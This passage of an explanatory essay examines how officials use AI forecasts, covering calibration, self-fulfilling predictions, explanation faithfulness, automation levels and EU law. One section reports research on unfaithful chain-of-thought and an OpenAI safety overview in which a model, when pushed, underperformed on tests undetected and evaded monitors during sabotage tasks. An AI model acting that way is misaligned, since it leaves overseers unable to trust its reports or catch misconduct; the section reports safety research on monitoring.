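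The argument also assumes that the system has forecast the event that matters to her decision. The forecast of 0.30 is for at least 20 confirmed cases of any strain. If the vaccine works against only one strain, which causes 60% of outbreaks, the probability of an outbreak that it could prevent is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. This is below her threshold, so she should not buy, even though the original forecast is sound and above it. The system's accuracy record would not reveal this mistake.

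Precise questions make forecasts easier to score, but they can leave out what the decision-maker cares about. De Neufville writes that it is hard to know what to do with the probability of one outcome alone, because decision-makers also need to know what would make that outcome more or less likely. A question's wording can affect even an expert's forecast. When Alexander put his question about colds to a human superforecaster, she answered 5–10%, depending on how she read an ambiguity in it.

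A forecast also can't determine the probability at which the officer should buy, because that threshold depends on what she counts as a loss. She still chooses the threshold if she defers to the software only on the probability, but if she also defers on whether to buy, that choice passes to whoever set the threshold in the software. Even when the software gives only a score, the law may treat that score as a decision if others rely on it heavily enough.

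### Forecasts that change what they predict

Deferring is harder to defend when acting on a forecast changes the outcome. In the original vaccine case, buying the vaccine reduced the damage from an outbreak but not the chance of one. Now suppose that vaccination also prevents most outbreaks, reducing the probability of one from 0.30 to 0.05. The system forecasts 0.30, the officer buys the vaccine, and no outbreak comes. A newspaper then reports that the department spent 1 million on a false alarm.

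If the same thing happens every year for twenty years, she can expect one outbreak instead of six. The forecasts of 0.30 will then look much too high, and their expected Brier score will be 0.11. A rival system that forecast 0.05 every year would score about 0.05. But if she switches to the rival because of its better record, she will stop buying vaccine, and outbreaks will again occur in 30% of years.

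Perdomo and colleagues called this kind of problem "performative prediction" in a 2020 paper of that name. They studied what happens when developers keep retraining a model on outcomes that its predictions have influenced. Sometimes the process settles on a model that is accurate for the outcomes it helps to cause. That can't happen in the officer's case as long as she follows her threshold, because any forecast above 0.2 leads her to buy, which makes the true probability 0.05, and any forecast below 0.2 leads her not to buy, which makes it 0.30.

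Alur and colleagues point out that in financial markets, too, if many traders have good AI forecasters, prices will change in response and later forecasts will become harder. Xu and colleagues list handling such feedback among the unsolved research problems.

A forecast can also help cause the outcome it predicts. If a model predicts that a certain type of patient will do badly even with treatment, doctors may withhold the treatment. The patients then do badly, and the model looks accurate. *When Accurate Prediction Models Yield Harmful Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (van Amsterdam et al., 2025) shows that a model can harm patients in this way and still be good at distinguishing those who will do well from those who will do badly after doctors start using it, so checking its accuracy again would not reveal the harm.

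They also argue that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for decisions, because changing what happened to patients would have changed its calibration. This is convincing when the decision is meant to change the predicted outcome, but it doesn't apply to every forecast. In the original vaccine case, the forecasts could stay calibrated for decades and still save money, just as a rain forecast helps people decide whether to carry an umbrella without affecting the rain.

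Where actions do affect the outcome, the officer needs a separate forecast for each option. Here, the probability of an outbreak is 0.30 if she doesn't buy and 0.05 if she does. If an outbreak costs 5 million even when it comes despite the vaccine, the expected costs are:

- Do not buy: 0.30 × 5 million = 1.5 million
- Buy: 1 million + 0.05 × 5 million = 1.25 million

Buying saves 250,000 on average. Now suppose the vaccine reduces the probability only to 0.15. Buying then costs 1.75 million on average, so she shouldn't buy it, although the forecast without the vaccine is still 0.30. In general, she should buy when the difference between the two probabilities is greater than *C*/*L*, which is still 0.2. She can't calculate this difference from a single forecast.

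Conditional forecasts are harder to make and to check. The officer either buys the vaccine or doesn't, so she sees the outcome of only one option. Past records can also mislead. If departments mostly bought vaccine when they already saw signs of an outbreak, the records may show more outbreaks in the years when they bought it. A language model given those records may therefore underestimate the vaccine's effect. A randomised trial gives a better estimate of that effect, and the forecaster can then concentrate on estimating the risk without the vaccine.

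### Auditing the record

A single outcome can't show that a forecast of 0.30 was wrong, and a forecast can be wrong even when good reasons accompany it. The officer can still check the forecast's inputs and the wording of the question before she acts, but the main task of someone overseeing a forecasting system is to audit a long series of its forecasts.

Checking a system's probabilities takes more forecasts than people might expect. If the chance of an outbreak really is 0.30 every year and nobody acts on the forecasts, there is still a 17% chance of five years in a row without one and a 3% chance of ten. If the system gives 0.30 when the true figure is 0.15, an auditor needs about 64 independent forecasts for an 80% chance of detecting the error with an ordinary statistical test. A department that makes one forecast a year would need about 64 years. One with 200 districts could collect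 that many forecasts in a season, but outbreaks spread between neighbouring districts, so the forecasts would not be independent and the auditor would need more.

The auditor should have the department record each forecast before the outcome is known, along with the exact question, the version of the system and what the officer did next. The version matters because a supplier may replace the underlying model without changing the product's name, and the old record is then weak evidence about the new system. The auditor can compare the system's Brier score with that of a simple rule, such as repeating the average rate of outbreaks from past years. She should look separately at forecasts between about 0.1 and 0.3, because errors there are the most likely to reverse a purchasing decision.

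The auditor also has to separate the cases in which the department acted. If the officer always buys vaccine when the forecast is above 0.2, the vaccine will affect the outcome after every high forecast. Outcomes from similar districts that had no vaccine can help, unless those districts went without it because their risk was lower. The auditor can also ask the system to forecast the number of cases over the next week, before a new vaccination campaign could have much effect. This would give her 52 results a year for each district, though a system that is good at predicting next week may still be poor at predicting next season.

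## Explaining

An auditor may need dozens of forecasts to judge a forecasting system, but the officer has only one and must decide this week whether to buy the vaccine. An explanation might help her judge that forecast now, but how much it helps depends on the kind of explanation she gets.

### Four kinds of explanation

Suppose the officer asks why the forecast of an outbreak is 0.30. People use the word "explanation" for four quite different answers.

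| Kind | Example | What she can check |
|---|---|---|
| Account of the computation | "The clinics' case counts raised the estimate from 0.20 to 0.30." | Whether the forecast falls when she removes the counts |
| Justification | "Cases are rising and few children have had the vaccine, so an outbreak is fairly likely." | Whether the reasons are true and support the figure |
| Evidence | A clinic's report of three patients with an unfamiliar rash | Whether the clinic saw these patients |
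| Contrast | "The forecast is 0.30 and not last year's 0.10 because fewer children have had the vaccine." | Whether vaccination has fallen, and by enough to matter |

Unlike an account of the computation, a justification describes the region rather than the software, so it can be sound even if the model never used it. For example, the model might have produced 0.30 mainly because the month was January, and then written a sensible paragraph about vaccination rates.

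The contrast to explain depends on what the officer expected, which Miller (2023) calls the "foil" in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* If she expected last year's figure of 0.10, the fall in vaccination may be the explanation she needs. If she expected 0.60 because of news from a neighbouring region, she needs to know what keeps the risk down, such as the coming school holidays.

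In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) judges explanations by their faithfulness, plausibility and utility. A faithful explanation reflects the model's computation, a plausible one seems coherent and understandable to people, and a useful one helps them achieve their goal. A plausible explanation that isn't faithful can give users unjustified confidence in the output.

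An explanation of a forecast can mislead even when it is meant to be faithful to the model. A common method is to remove one input, run the model again and see how much the forecast changes. Suppose two laboratories send records of the same patients. The forecast is 0.20 with neither set of records and 0.30 with either set or both. Removing just one set doesn't change the forecast, so this method attributes no effect to either set, although together they raised the forecast by 0.10.

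Shapley values, a method from game theory, deal with this by adding the inputs in every possible order and averaging what each one contributes. Each laboratory adds 0.10 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so each gets 0.05. The two values correctly sum to 0.10, but an officer who reads "Laboratory A: 0.05" may expect the forecast to fall to 0.25 if she deletes A's records, when it would stay at 0.30.

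### The verification argument

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld offer a theory of when explanations help in *In Search of Verifiability*. It covers single decisions in which an AI system makes a recommendation and a person makes the final choice. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the decision-maker verify the output.
2. For most tasks, no explanation makes verification cheap.
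3. Therefore, for most tasks, explanations will not help.

Fok and Weld count an explanation as helpful only if it produces synergy, meaning that a person with AI performs better than either the person or the AI alone. An explanation that merely persuades a weak forecaster to copy a strong system may improve her results without producing synergy.

The reasoning behind the first premise is that someone who cannot tell good advice from bad must either follow all of it, and do exactly as well as the AI, or follow none of it, and do as well as she would alone.

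This leaves out a middle course. An officer may know from experience that case counts are unreliable in holiday weeks. If an account of the computation shows that the forecast depends heavily on such a week, she can give the forecast less weight without verifying it. Fok and Weld accept that people can rely on AI selectively in this way, as when a photographer overrides automatic exposure in snow, but they doubt that explanations often help people do so. The first premise is more convincing as a rule of thumb than as a strict condition.

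Mazes are the best case for the argument. Suppose a person can solve 70% of mazes by herself, and an AI draws a correct path through 60%. She can trace each path in seconds, accept the correct ones and try the other mazes herself. If the mazes the AI gets wrong are no harder for her than the rest, her success rate rises to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88, even though the AI is less accurate than she is.

Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, for which finding a solution can take exponentially long but checking a proposed one is quick. Even in a maze, checking a drawn path can confirm that there is a way out but can't rule one out, because another path may work even if the drawn one crosses a wall. The explanation also has to fit the question. If the AI says which of three exits is nearest, a path to that exit does little to confirm the answer, but the shortest paths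 to all three would confirm it.

No drawing can do the same for a forecast. The officer can confirm that the clinics reported the cases and that vaccination has fallen, and still not know whether 0.30 is the right probability. She will not know even after she sees the outcome. The second premise therefore applies especially to forecasts.

She can, however, check parts of a forecast, such as the batch of cases that a laboratory uploaded twice, which raised the forecast from 0.10 to 0.35. If the explanation lists the batches, she may notice that two contain the same patients. She can then delete one, rerun the forecast and avoid a purchase that isn't worth its cost.

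Fok and Weld accept that verification is a matter of degree and that an explanation can reveal a serious flaw. One of their examples is a system that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan but highlights something outside the lung. They expect such cases to be rare, for two reasons. A system can reach a wrong answer for a credible reason, so nothing looks wrong. It can also reach a right answer for a bad reason, in which case someone who spots the flaw may wrongly reject the answer, and at best has to solve the problem from scratch. The duplicated batch avoids the second difficulty, because the officer can correct the input and leave the remaining work to the software.

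The studies that Fok and Weld collected fit their theory almost too well. Their table has 29 rows, each for one task in a study. In all five rows where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation, people achieved synergy with the AI. In 21 of the other 24, they didn't. In the remaining three, they did, but they also achieved it with only recommendations and confidence scores.

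But Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were known. Two of the rows involve written reasons for answers to multiple-choice questions about long texts, and Fok and Weld counted only the successful one as verifiable. This may be justified, since the successful explanations were interactive, but predictions made before the experiments would be better evidence.

### Experiments with explanations

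In a well-known 2021 experiment, Bansal and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer logic questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

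In experiments with mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations could reduce overreliance on AI. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, so an explanation helps when it makes checking much easier than solving the problem unaided. A path drawn through a tiny maze helps little, because a person can solve the maze as quickly as she can check the path. This adds to the verification argument, because people may not read an explanation that makes checking possible if checking is tedious.

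Both experiments are now dated, because assistants that write fluent reasons and link to sources have become common. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to these assistants. They asked 208 people to imagine publishing assessments of whether claims were true. Each person saw eight claims from professional fact-checking websites, each with a language model's verdict and a percentage for its certainty. For each claim, they could use the verdict or decide that the claim needed more research. The researchers chose the claims so that half of the verdicts were wrong.

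One group saw only the verdict and the percentage. Another also saw an explanation of the verdict, and a third saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, which identified agreements and conflicts in the evidence. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. According to the explanation of the verdict, this distorted a quotation that applied only to badly placed windmills.

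Everyone could open two documents that the model had used, on the same screen, and had up to five minutes per claim.

| Group | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | People who opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 73% | 36% | 83% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

The differences in how often people used the AI's verdicts were not statistically significant. All three groups chose well, by using a right verdict or declining a wrong one, between 68% and 70% of the time. However, people with a written explanation were much less likely to open all the evidence.

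People with explanations read less and chose about as well as people without them, so reading less could simply be efficient. But the researchers had edited the explanations to make sure they worked as intended, and the explanations quoted the evidence closely. Warren and colleagues warn that a model could mislead people by quoting selectively, and that people would be less likely to notice this in longer or more complex documents.

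The experiment can't show how much the evidence helped, because every group received it. It does suggest that people will read evidence that is easy to access. Almost two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, whereas in earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10–28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. Some participants also trusted documents more if they contained statistics, even though the researchers had hidden the documents' sources. An officer may likewise find a clinic's report convincing because it is full of numbers.

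Other recent evidence suggests that explanations persuade people more than they help them judge advice. In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues found that explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, but they found no sign that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

### Explanations that models write about themselves

A language model can also write out its reasoning in steps, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. These steps may well affect the answer, but they are generated text, and they can leave out something that influenced the answer even though they look like an account of the computation.

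In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested whether AI models' written reasoning disclosed what had influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. Models switched to the hinted answer much more often than to other answers, so the hints must have caused many of the switches. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning only 25% of the time, and in the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model 39% of the time.

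Anthropic has since reported that its newer models no longer use such hints. This makes them harder to mislead but makes the test less informative, because if a model ignores the hint, researchers can't find out whether its reasoning would have disclosed the hint's influence.

The officer can run a similar test on her own requests. Suppose she mentions that her director thinks the risk is low, and the system forecasts 0.15, citing mild weather. When she deletes the remark, the forecast rises to 0.30 with the same explanation. The weather may be relevant, but it can't account for the difference, which is large enough to reverse her decision. Since forecasts vary from run to run, she should repeat each version several times before concluding that the remark caused the difference.

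Developers also rely on chains of thought to detect misbehaviour by a model. A monitor, usually another AI system, reads the reasoning for signs that the model is breaking rules or concealing something. How easily a monitor can do this is called the model's monitorability. In 2025, several OpenAI researchers co-authored a paper that called this monitoring valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo recalled when OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model.

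OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of Astra, reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling its own chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected and could sometimes get past monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

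OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides coded messages in ordinary text, and its other tests suggest that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. OpenAI was assessing its own product, but it has little reason to exaggerate the loss of monitorability.

Model architecture may further weaken this kind of monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design in which a model passes information through the same layers repeatedly and can do more of its work without writing anything down. Several safety experts were less concerned about the design's effect on Astra than about other companies copying and extending it until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

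OpenAI tested whether Astra could hide misconduct, not whether it explains ordinary answers faithfully, so the results do not show that it would give false reasons for an outbreak forecast. They do mean that a chain of thought with no sign of misconduct is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. Similarly, the officer could interpret her empty alert screen only if she knew how often the filter missed reports.

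How much an explanation's faithfulness matters depends on who is reading it. Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability. A correct path through a maze is useful even if the AI solved the maze another way and drew the path afterwards. But an overseer who has to predict how a system will behave next season needs faithful explanations. If the forecasts depend on the month but the explanations are about vaccination, she won't foresee how the system will behave when an outbreak comes in July.

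### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller thinks the problem begins with the recommendation, before any explanation is given. He imagines two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then gives reasons, while Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you evidence for and against it. He argues that most decision support resembles Bluster, because it draws attention to one option and its explanations support that option and count against the others.

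His alternative, which he calls "evaluative AI", resembles Prudence. The system may narrow the options but generally doesn't recommend one. The decision-maker chooses an option to examine, and the system shows the evidence for and against it. In Miller's example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions reduces seven possible diagnoses to three. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the tool shows that the lesion's colour and occasional bleeding support this diagnosis, while its asymmetry and itchiness count against it.

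Miller bases the proposal on research into how people reason. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on one idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. Those who made the best decisions quickly formed a hypothesis and looked for evidence against it. A system that offers evidence against any option would support this way of working. Miller intends the proposal for infrequent, medium- or high-stakes decisions for which a person is accountable, which describes the officer's purchase quite well.

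Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that measures each piece of evidence by its weight:

weight of evidence = log [Pr(evidence | hypothesis) / Pr(evidence | alternatives)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. For example, a clinic's report of an unfamiliar rash is three times as likely before an outbreak as in other years, so its weight, using natural logarithms, is log 3, or about 1.10. The absence of a report is half as likely before an outbreak as in other years, so its weight is log 0.5, or about −0.69. Adding 1.10 to the logarithm of the starting odds is another form of Bayes' rule, and again raises a probability of 0.15 to 0.35.

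Adding the weights of several pieces of evidence is valid only if the pieces are independent, given whether the hypothesis is true. If two clinics report the same patients and the system counts both reports, the probability of an outbreak rises to 0.61 instead of 0.35. A list of pros and cons would show the two reports as separate points in favour of an outbreak.

In two experiments, Le and colleagues asked people to judge whether house prices were low, medium or high. Some saw the AI's prediction with the evidence for it, some saw only that evidence, and the rest saw evidence about all three price levels without a prediction. People who saw evidence about all three made more accurate decisions and relied less on wrong predictions than those who saw the AI's prediction, though they were slightly more likely to miss correct ones. The result is encouraging, but Miller, one of the researchers,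 was testing an approach he had proposed himself.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, had less success. He gave 375 people in Germany 20 personal characteristics, such as age and education, for each of four individuals and asked them to estimate the probability that each individual earned more than the median income. More accurate estimates earned a larger bonus. In the version closest to Miller's proposal, participants could press buttons to see the evidence on each side. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better.

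| What people had | People | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

The AI alone scored 0.178. The differences between the groups' scores were not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that Miller's approach made people's estimates worse. With only four estimates per person, it could also have missed a modest benefit. But the group that could request evidence scored worst, and everyone who received evidence took longer.

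This may be partly because people didn't look at the evidence. Only 63% of those with buttons opened it in every round, and Miller had warned that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too. The people in Le and colleagues' experiments did not have to ask for the evidence. When Kornowicz asked participants how they had made their estimates, those without AI mentioned 3.1 personal characteristics on average, compared with 1.6 for those with evidence on request. People evidently still left some of the thinking to the software when it gave no recommendation.

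Neither study tested experts making decisions they would be held accountable for, so Miller's proposal remains unproven in the setting he had in mind. It would also give the officer a list of evidence for and against an outbreak, when she needs a probability to compare with her threshold of 0.2. Miller's objection applies more directly to a screen that displays "buy" than to one that displays 0.30, because a forecast leaves the decision to the user.

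The software could show her the evidence, ask for her own estimate and only then display the forecast. Psychologists call this kind of intervention "cognitive forcing". Miller cites experiments in which it slightly reduced overreliance but did not significantly improve people's performance, and people disliked it more than the other designs. He regards it as Bluster pausing before he speaks. For a purchase of 1 million made once a year, even a slight benefit would justify the extra few minutes.

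### The right to an explanation

European law gives a right to an explanation to the people affected by a decision, rather than to the decision-makers who use the software. The General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions about them. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice explained what this requires in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

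The Court held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to the personal data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither would be intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

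Under the judgment, an explanation must therefore be faithful to the principles actually applied, and a contrast may be a good way to give one. A plausible justification written afterwards would not meet this standard if it were unrelated to how the company reached the score.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that organisations base on the output of AI systems. It covers most of the high-risk systems on the Act's list, which includes systems for hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right can also cover decisions that a human official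 makes with a system's help. It applies only where EU law does not already provide it elsewhere.

Nobody could use Article 86 to demand an explanation of the officer's bulk purchase, because the purchase isn't a decision about an individual. A patient might have a claim if the department used a high-risk system to decide who was eligible for scarce doses and turned her away. Suppose the department tells her that the system recorded her age as 64 and that anyone over 65 would have qualified. If she is 64, she learns only that the rule excludes her. If she is 66, she has found an error and can contest the decision. In either case she can check the recorded age, even though she can't verify the system's forecast of her risk.

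### Checking or ceasing to check

An overseer may rely on an explanation instead of making the check it was meant to support. Suppose the officer opens the clinics' records behind 80% of forecasts when there is no explanation and 55% when there is one. If she finds 60% of input errors when she opens the records, she catches 48% of errors without explanations and 33% with them. She would have to catch another 15 in every 100 errors from the explanations alone to make up for the records she no longer opens.

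These figures are invented, but an organisation can measure its own. It can log which records people open with and without explanations. It can also add known errors to practice cases, such as duplicated batches and out-of-date counts, and compare how many of the errors people catch with and without explanations. Asking people whether the explanations help is a poor substitute. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, people rated written explanations as more helpful than a verdict alone, but they were no better at deciding when to use the verdict.

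An explanation should show the number of cases, the clinics that reported them and the date of each report, so that the officer can check the forecast. A summary such as "cases are rising in the north" gives her a reason to accept the forecast but nothing to check. The records should open beside the explanation, since few people follow links to outside sources. The explanation should also include what would lower the forecast. If deleting one laboratory's batch would take it from 0.35 to 0.10, the officer knows which laboratory to call before she spends the million.

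## Where support becomes the decision

An explanation gives reasons for an output, but the output may already contain part of the officer's decision. If the software shows a forecast of 0.30, she still has to compare it with her threshold, but if it shows "buy", the software has already made that comparison. Many outputs, such as a red label or a pre-filled order form, fall between these two.

### Informing and recommending

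An output informs if it describes the situation, and it recommends if it favours one of the options. We can tell them apart by changing the costs and losses while keeping the evidence the same. If the correct output changes, it is a recommendation, because it can be right only for someone with particular costs and losses. A forecast of 0.30 informs because it would stay the same. "Buy" is a recommendation because it suits the officer but not the neighbouring department, whose threshold is 0.4.

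A risk score with a cut-off combines information with a recommendation. If the software colours every forecast above 0.2 red, the colour adds a recommendation to the forecast. Labels such as "high risk" do the same, since someone has to decide where "high" begins.

Kentucky's courts provide evidence on how much a recommendation influences judges beyond the risk score itself. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, the state scored defendants awaiting trial from 0 to 24 and classed 0–5 as low risk, 6–13 as moderate and 14–24 as high. Judges at first saw only the scores. From June 2011, they also received a recommendation to be lenient if the risk was low or moderate, so they received one for a defendant with 13 points but not for one with 14. Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that these recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40%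 in marginal cases.

The judges already had the scores, so the recommendations gave them little new information about the defendants. Albright suggests that recommendations change what judges stand to lose from certain decisions, and a version of the vaccine case shows how this could happen. Suppose the officer expects criticism if she buys vaccine and no outbreak comes, and she counts that criticism as a loss of 500,000. Buying then costs her 1 + 0.5(1 − *p*) million and not buying costs 5*p* million, so she buys only when *p* exceeds about 0.27. If a "buy" recommendation protects her from the criticism, her threshold returns to 0.2. With a forecast of 0.25, she would buy only if the software recommended it, even though the recommendation adds no evidence.

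However, recommendations do not always change much. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), a legal organisation, found that reforms based on risk scores in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations. This can be consistent with Albright's estimate, which covers marginal cases in bail decisions rather than everyone the courts imprisoned.

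A default option decides what happens if nobody acts. Recall the software that flagged 28 of 200 districts, of which nine had an outbreak. Suppose the officer has time to check only ten of the flagged districts before the supplier's deadline. The default then settles the other 18, at these expected costs:

| Default for the 18 unchecked districts | Officer's department | Neighbouring department |
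|---|---|---|
| No purchase without approval | 28.9 million | 14.5 million |
| Purchase unless someone cancels | 18 million | 18 million |

The better default is to buy the vaccine in her department but not in the neighbouring one, where it averts a smaller loss. A default is therefore a recommendation, and it is also the decision whenever nobody examines the case.

Ranked lists are harder to classify. A list of districts in order of probability passes the test for informing, because the order would stay the same if the losses changed. But if the officer has time to read only the first 20 of 200 entries, the ranking settles the outcome for the other 180 districts, which get no vaccine and are never considered. So we also need to ask how an organisation uses an output, and in particular how often a different output would have changed the result.

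### Eighteen experiments

Engineers have long suspected that the more work a machine does, the worse people perform after it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation), call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis, led by Onnasch, of 18 experiments.

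Within each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions of the system by degree of automation, with manual work at the bottom, and by how well people performed with them. They treated two versions as tied on performance if the difference was not statistically significant. They calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. Without ties, it is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If three systems rank 1, 2, 3 by automation and 1, 3, 2 by performance, two pairs agree and one disagrees, so tau is 1/3.

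Averaged across the experiments, the results were as follows.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | One-tailed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.509 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.337 | 0.031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 0.049 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.242 | 0.056 |

Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is happening in the system and what will happen next. The researchers measured it partly by questioning people and partly by counting errors, such as following advice without noticing it was wrong.

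More automation thus went with better routine performance, worse performance after a failure and lower situation awareness. The benefit is much better established than the harm. The tests were one-tailed, so they looked for an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would double the p-values for failure performance and situation awareness to about 0.06 and 0.10. Tau measures only how consistently the rankings agree, so −0.337 does not show how much worse people performed after a failure.

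The researchers then looked for conditions that made the trade-off stronger. In six experiments, some versions of the system only supplied or analysed information, while others also selected actions. Across these experiments, tau averaged 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The researchers concluded that the harm is most likely when automation moves from the second of the four stages, analysing information, to the third, selecting actions. They suggest that people keep track of a situation better when they choose the action themselves. An officer who must decide about each district has a reason to look at its case counts, and loses that reason if the screen already displays "buy".

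This claim has become influential, but −0.90 is weak evidence for it. The researchers found the pattern by searching the data afterwards, and the results they list for individual experiments imply that only two of the six measured performance after a failure.

A newer experiment by Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, supports the claim. In it, 204 students controlled simulated air traffic. For half of them, the software highlighted every pair of aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and the students had to work out which pairs would come too close and intervene. For the other half, the software moved one of the aircraft by itself. Both versions missed the same six of 30 conflicts, and students who had only the highlighting resolved the missed conflicts faster. The more automated version both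 selected actions and carried them out, so the experiment can't show which of the two slowed people down.

### The objection from complex work

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four experiments used anyone else. One tested military personnel on a task outside their expertise, another used an imagined future task, and the other two tested air traffic controllers and airline pilots. Only the experiment with controllers measured performance after a failure, and it did not find that people performed worse with more automation. None of the four found lower situation awareness with more automation.

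Jamieson and Skraaning argue that the meta-analysis may predict how people handle simple tasks that they can learn in a few hours, but that complex systems differ in kind. They also cite a report for the US aviation regulator in which several airlines had tried and abandoned policies based on fixed levels of automation. Pilots could switch each automatic feature on or off separately, and the combinations did not form a single scale.

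*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports a test of the effect with licensed operating crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. Contrary to the prediction, situation awareness rose with the degree of automation. The expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

In their reply, Wickens and colleagues object that the automation in this experiment, a computer system that guided crews through procedures, never failed. The failure was a plant valve that did not close, and a working support tool might well help a crew deal with that. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare the benefit with the harm. It had only eight crews in each condition, which may have been too few to detect an effect. Its measure of situation awareness tested whether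 operators knew which readings were important, but not whether they knew the readings themselves, as they also needed to. The crews' own ratings of how far the automation had left them out of the loop did fit the lumberjack effect.

The first objection is the strongest, because researchers can't observe how people cope with a tool's failure if the tool never fails. But removing evidence against the lumberjack effect in complex work doesn't provide evidence for it. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for real work settings.

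### Language models

The 18 experiments measured how people cope, often within seconds, when automation stops or makes an error in tasks such as controlling aircraft. A language model rarely stops working, but it writes wrong paragraphs in the same style as right ones, and an officer using it may have a week to notice an error. For her, the closest equivalent to performance after a failure is whether she catches the wrong paragraph, which the experiments mostly did not measure.

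The explanation for the effect applies to current tools better than the numbers do. If people keep track of a situation partly because they have to choose, a model that recommends an option should weaken the officer's grasp of her region more than one that only supplies case counts. The house-price experiments by Le and colleagues fit this explanation, since people relied less on wrong predictions when they saw evidence for every option and no recommendation. But Kornowicz found no such benefit, so the explanation also needs more testing with current tools.

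Recent frameworks for language models adopt the idea of levels without new measurements. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (2026) defines four levels of autonomy by analogy with those for self-driving cars. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), on AI agents that manage computer networks, proposes a rule that more autonomy makes failures more severe. An agent that only advises can mislead people and waste their time, while one that can act may also make an unsafe change that is hard for engineers to reverse. The paper acknowledges that the rule is qualitative and based on what each kind of agent can do. The reasoning is sound, but it concerns the damage an agent can do directly and barely addresses whether people notice its mistakes.

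### Where EU law draws the line

European law has to classify systems that prepare decisions as well as those that make them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards.

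Article 22 seems easy to avoid if read literally, because an organisation could have software produce a score and an employee sign the refusal. The EU Court of Justice closed part of this gap in December 2023 in case C-634/21, about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score, and the applicant asked the agency for information about the score. SCHUFA argued that it only helped lenders, who made the decisions themselves.

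The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal. The judges were also concerned that applicants would otherwise lack effective protection, because SCHUFA would not count as making a decision and the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

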